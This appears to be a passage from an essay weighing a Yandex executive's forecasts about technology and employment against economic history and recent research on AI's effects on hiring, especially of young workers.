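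Sebrant could reply that later generations did live better, and Allen's figures support this. Multiplying the wage growth of the two periods (1.12 × 2.23 ≈ 2.5) shows that the average wage in 1900 bought about two and a half times as much as in 1780. On Allen's account, the profits of the bad decades even helped to bring about the good ones. But more than nine-tenths of the gain came after 1840, too late for many of the people who had suffered in the earlier decades. Their grandchildren's prosperity doesn't settle the moral question of whether this was fair.

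The history of Sebrant's own country is much harder to reconcile with "no moral catastrophe". In the 1926 census about 82% of the Soviet population was rural, close to the figure he started from. In 1929 the government began forcing peasants into collective farms on a large scale, and it seized their grain, partly to pay for industrial machinery. The famine of 1932–33 killed more than five million people. It shows how much depends on who controls the change and what they are willing to do to those in its way. It is not an argument against mechanised farming, because tractors did not cause it.

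The original Luddites also cared about control. They were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, often in workshops whose owners used the machines to cut wages or to replace trained workers with cheaper ones. Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss the modern version in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers disrupted by AI, sees the same power struggle today, with bosses using new technology as leverage to "deskill and destabilize" their staff. If he is right, telling workers that society always changes doesn't address their complaint, which is about who gains from the change.

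The comparison has another weakness when applied to AI. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors could not do the jobs there. If machines are "equal partners" in intellectual work, as Sebrant said in 2017, people who lose one job to them may find that machines can do the next one too. His picture of shopkeepers' children happily doing something else also depends on the change being slow. Over several generations, much of the adjustment happens as young people choose other work, but if an occupation shrinks in five years, people in their forties have to retrain.

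### Robots enslaving humanity

Sebrant called the question of when robots would enslave humanity obvious. He mainly complained that it bored him, and did not say there was no risk. The question is badly framed, since answering it means giving a date and assuming that machines will want slaves. A better question is whether developers can keep a system within the limits they set as it becomes more capable. In about 2021, when Alice still had trouble following a conversation, it was easy to think that this question could wait.

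Fears about AI looked more urgent by May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published the one-sentence statement. Unlike the intellectuals Sebrant had met at conferences, these signatories ran AI companies. By his 2017 rule that people in technology companies forecast better than outsiders, their worry deserves some weight.

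## What he said about ChatGPT and jobs from 2023

Sebrant has two documented appearances since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: a meetup in St Petersburg in March 2023 and a university lecture in Belgrade in October 2024. At the meetup he said that people in technology companies lose their jobs to colleagues who learn the new tools faster, not to robots. Economists have since collected a good deal of evidence on this claim.

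### The ChatGPT meetup at ITMO

ITMO University held the meetup on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Several dozen students and developers came, some to present projects from a competition on applying machine learning. Two master's students had made an animated film about AI, and a graduate had used ChatGPT to analyse the design of objects. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia and required a foreign phone number to register, so anyone there who used it had gone to some trouble to get access.

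Sebrant moderated the discussion. According to ITMO.NEWS, he said that the initial hype around ChatGPT had continued even four months after its release. ChatGPT stayed popular, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users.

Sebrant's Yandex colleague Alexander Krainov made the larger forecasts that evening. Krainov expected people to take ChatGPT's abilities for granted within a year, and thought it would change their lives as much as the internet had. He also thought that generative networks could give every young child a separate teacher for each subject, which would be far too expensive with human teachers. His first forecast was too early, at least for the general public in the United States, where the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that only 23% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. There is no record of whether Sebrant agreed with any of these forecasts.

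Sebrant's one rule about jobs was to adapt quickly to changing circumstances, which is close to the first of his four rules from 2017. In about 2021, he had complained to ITMO.NEWS that conventional engineering education assumed people would learn what was in textbooks and then make similar things for the rest of their lives.

In 2023, Sebrant relied on his own observation that every high-tech company he visited still employed people. Workers were sometimes replaced, he said, "not by robots, but by their own teammates", who had been a little better at grasping the new technology.

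This idea is older than ChatGPT. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz wrote in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019) that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said much the same about workers in general. The idea is probably popular because it gives worried people something to do.

### Losing a job to a colleague

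The claim does not fit what he said in 2018 about call centres, where robots were replacing operators. In 2023 he may have meant only that skilled staff at technology companies were not being replaced.

Even there, it is hard to tell replacement by a colleague from replacement by a machine. Suppose ten people each write 20 product descriptions a week, 200 in total. Five of them learn to use a chatbot and now write 30 each, or 150 in total. The remaining 50 are enough work for only two and a half of the other five. Unless the company wants more descriptions, it can let two of the slower writers go. Those two could say that faster colleagues replaced them, but the colleagues already worked there and became faster by using the chatbot.

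Now suppose all ten follow Sebrant's advice and learn equally fast. Seven people writing 30 descriptions a week each can produce the 200 the company needs, so three may still lose their jobs. Adapting is good advice for one person because it helps decide who stays, but it can't protect all ten unless the company wants about 300 descriptions a week. That may happen, since customers often buy more when work gets cheaper, but it doesn't depend on how quickly the staff learn.

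Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came close to testing the claim directly in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. If quick learners were taking other people's work, chatbot users' earnings or hours should have risen relative to those of non-users. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

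People who learn quickly may also not stay ahead for long. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gave them a program that suggested replies. Agents with the program resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled hardly improved, so the gap between them narrowed. The program was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and newcomers gained some of their skill through its suggestions.

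The skill of using AI can lose its value as well. The meetup report mentioned a new job that AI had created, the prompt engineer, who specialises in asking a neural network for exactly what they want. Two years later the *Wall Street Journal* ran the article *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete* (2025). Models had become better at working out what users meant, and companies were training ordinary staff to write their own prompts.

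### People whom companies never hire

Sebrant's account covers people who lose their job to someone else on the team. It leaves out people the company would have hired if it had still needed them, and a visitor to the office would not notice that they were missing. If a company of 1,000 people usually hires 50 beginners a year and now hires 25, its headcount after a year is only 2.5% lower than it would have been. The company still employs people, as Sebrant said, but a young applicant's chances of being hired there have halved.

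The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied young workers in the United States, using monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, a large payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared occupations within the same firm so that a company's overall troubles would not look like an effect of AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older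 workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their later paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

This fits poorly with Sebrant's explanation, because people in their early twenties are not usually slow to learn new tools. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggested in the 2025 paper that language models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, and worse at what people learn through years of practice. If so, an experienced worker with a chatbot may do the work a junior used to do. One could still call that replacement by a colleague, but the junior would not have kept the job by learning to use the chatbot faster.

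In the interview from about 2021, Sebrant said that IT graduates had an easier start than other engineers because they could get work experience while still studying. In the 2025 paper, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. If companies need fewer beginners, it will be harder for students to get that experience.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US. According to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), they found that white-collar employment in the United States is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

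Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a generally poor job market could explain.

### How much of this is due to AI

The French and American researchers found a difference between exposed and less exposed jobs, and Statistics Canada found no broad effect. They may all be right about their own countries. The Stanford group also used a different measure from the Banque de France, looking at how many young people had jobs rather than how many got permanent ones.

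The Burning Glass figure is the hardest to attribute to AI. It depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The decline also began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it. The US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI is unlikely to have started the decline, though it could have deepened it later.

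Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI, as the French and Stanford researchers did, gives better evidence, but exposure shows only that AI could do some of the work, not that an employer used it. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger tried to address this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They used job advertisements to identify American firms that were recruiting people to bring generative AI into their business, and compared them with firms that weren't. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopting firms fell relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because more left. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, but it addresses the question more directly than a national trend does.

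Sebrant was probably right in 2023 that few people at technology companies had lost their jobs to AI. But he was too quick to conclude that whether people had work would depend mainly on learning the tools. American and French evidence suggests that the people most affected are those trying to get hired.

None of these researchers studied Russia, where unemployment was 3.5% in March 2023, then a record low. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that about 10% of the country's IT workers had left that year and not come back. Companies short of programmers had little reason to dismiss them, whatever AI could do, which may partly explain what Sebrant saw on his visits.

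### The Belgrade lecture

Sebrant's next documented appearance was nineteen months later, at a one-hour lecture at the University of Belgrade's Faculty of Electrical Engineering on 25 October 2024. The university's announcement, *Yandex* (2024), lists him as Yandex's director of strategic marketing, so he had apparently stayed on after the sale of the Russian business that July.

Only the lecture's abstract is available, and it doesn't mention jobs. It describes the competition between large language models as captivating, but gives more weight to "less visible developments", meaning the integration of AI into search, image editing and operating systems. It forecasts that this integration will accelerate. That was a safe forecast, since Google had begun putting AI-written summaries above its American search results in May 2024, and Apple released the first of its Apple Intelligence features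 for phones and computers three days after the lecture.

The abstract's other subject is robots. It describes "artificial general robotics" as a goal as exciting as artificial general intelligence, but doesn't define the term. By analogy, it probably means robots that can do many kinds of physical work instead of one task in one factory. Yandex also had an interest in robotics, since it was already running delivery robots in Russia.

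Such robots would matter for Sebrant's comparison of shopkeepers with peasants who left the plough for the city. If language models take over much office work, physical jobs are an obvious alternative, but these robots could take those jobs too. He may have discussed this in the lecture itself.

There is no record of Sebrant's views on regulating AI, or on its dangers, from either occasion. He could have commented in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In about 2021 he had been dismissive of calls to stop Facebook and Google, but the letter had a different target, and it would be a guess to say he felt the same about it.

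There is also no documented statement by Sebrant on AI agents. Tigran Khudaverdyan, whom a Russian news site identified as a Yandex representative, discussed them at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2025. According to www1.ru's *AI Will Replace Humans in Simple Tasks Within the Next Five Years*, he expected parents to tell an AI to call kindergartens, ask about conditions and recommend one. Another agent would answer the kindergarten's phone, and another would replace the woman at the car dealership who transfers callers to a sales manager.

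Khudaverdyan was describing simpler work than Sebrant had in mind at the meetup, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But the receptionist in Khudaverdyan's example loses her job to software, and being quicker than her colleagues would not help her. The five years he gave end in mid-2030.
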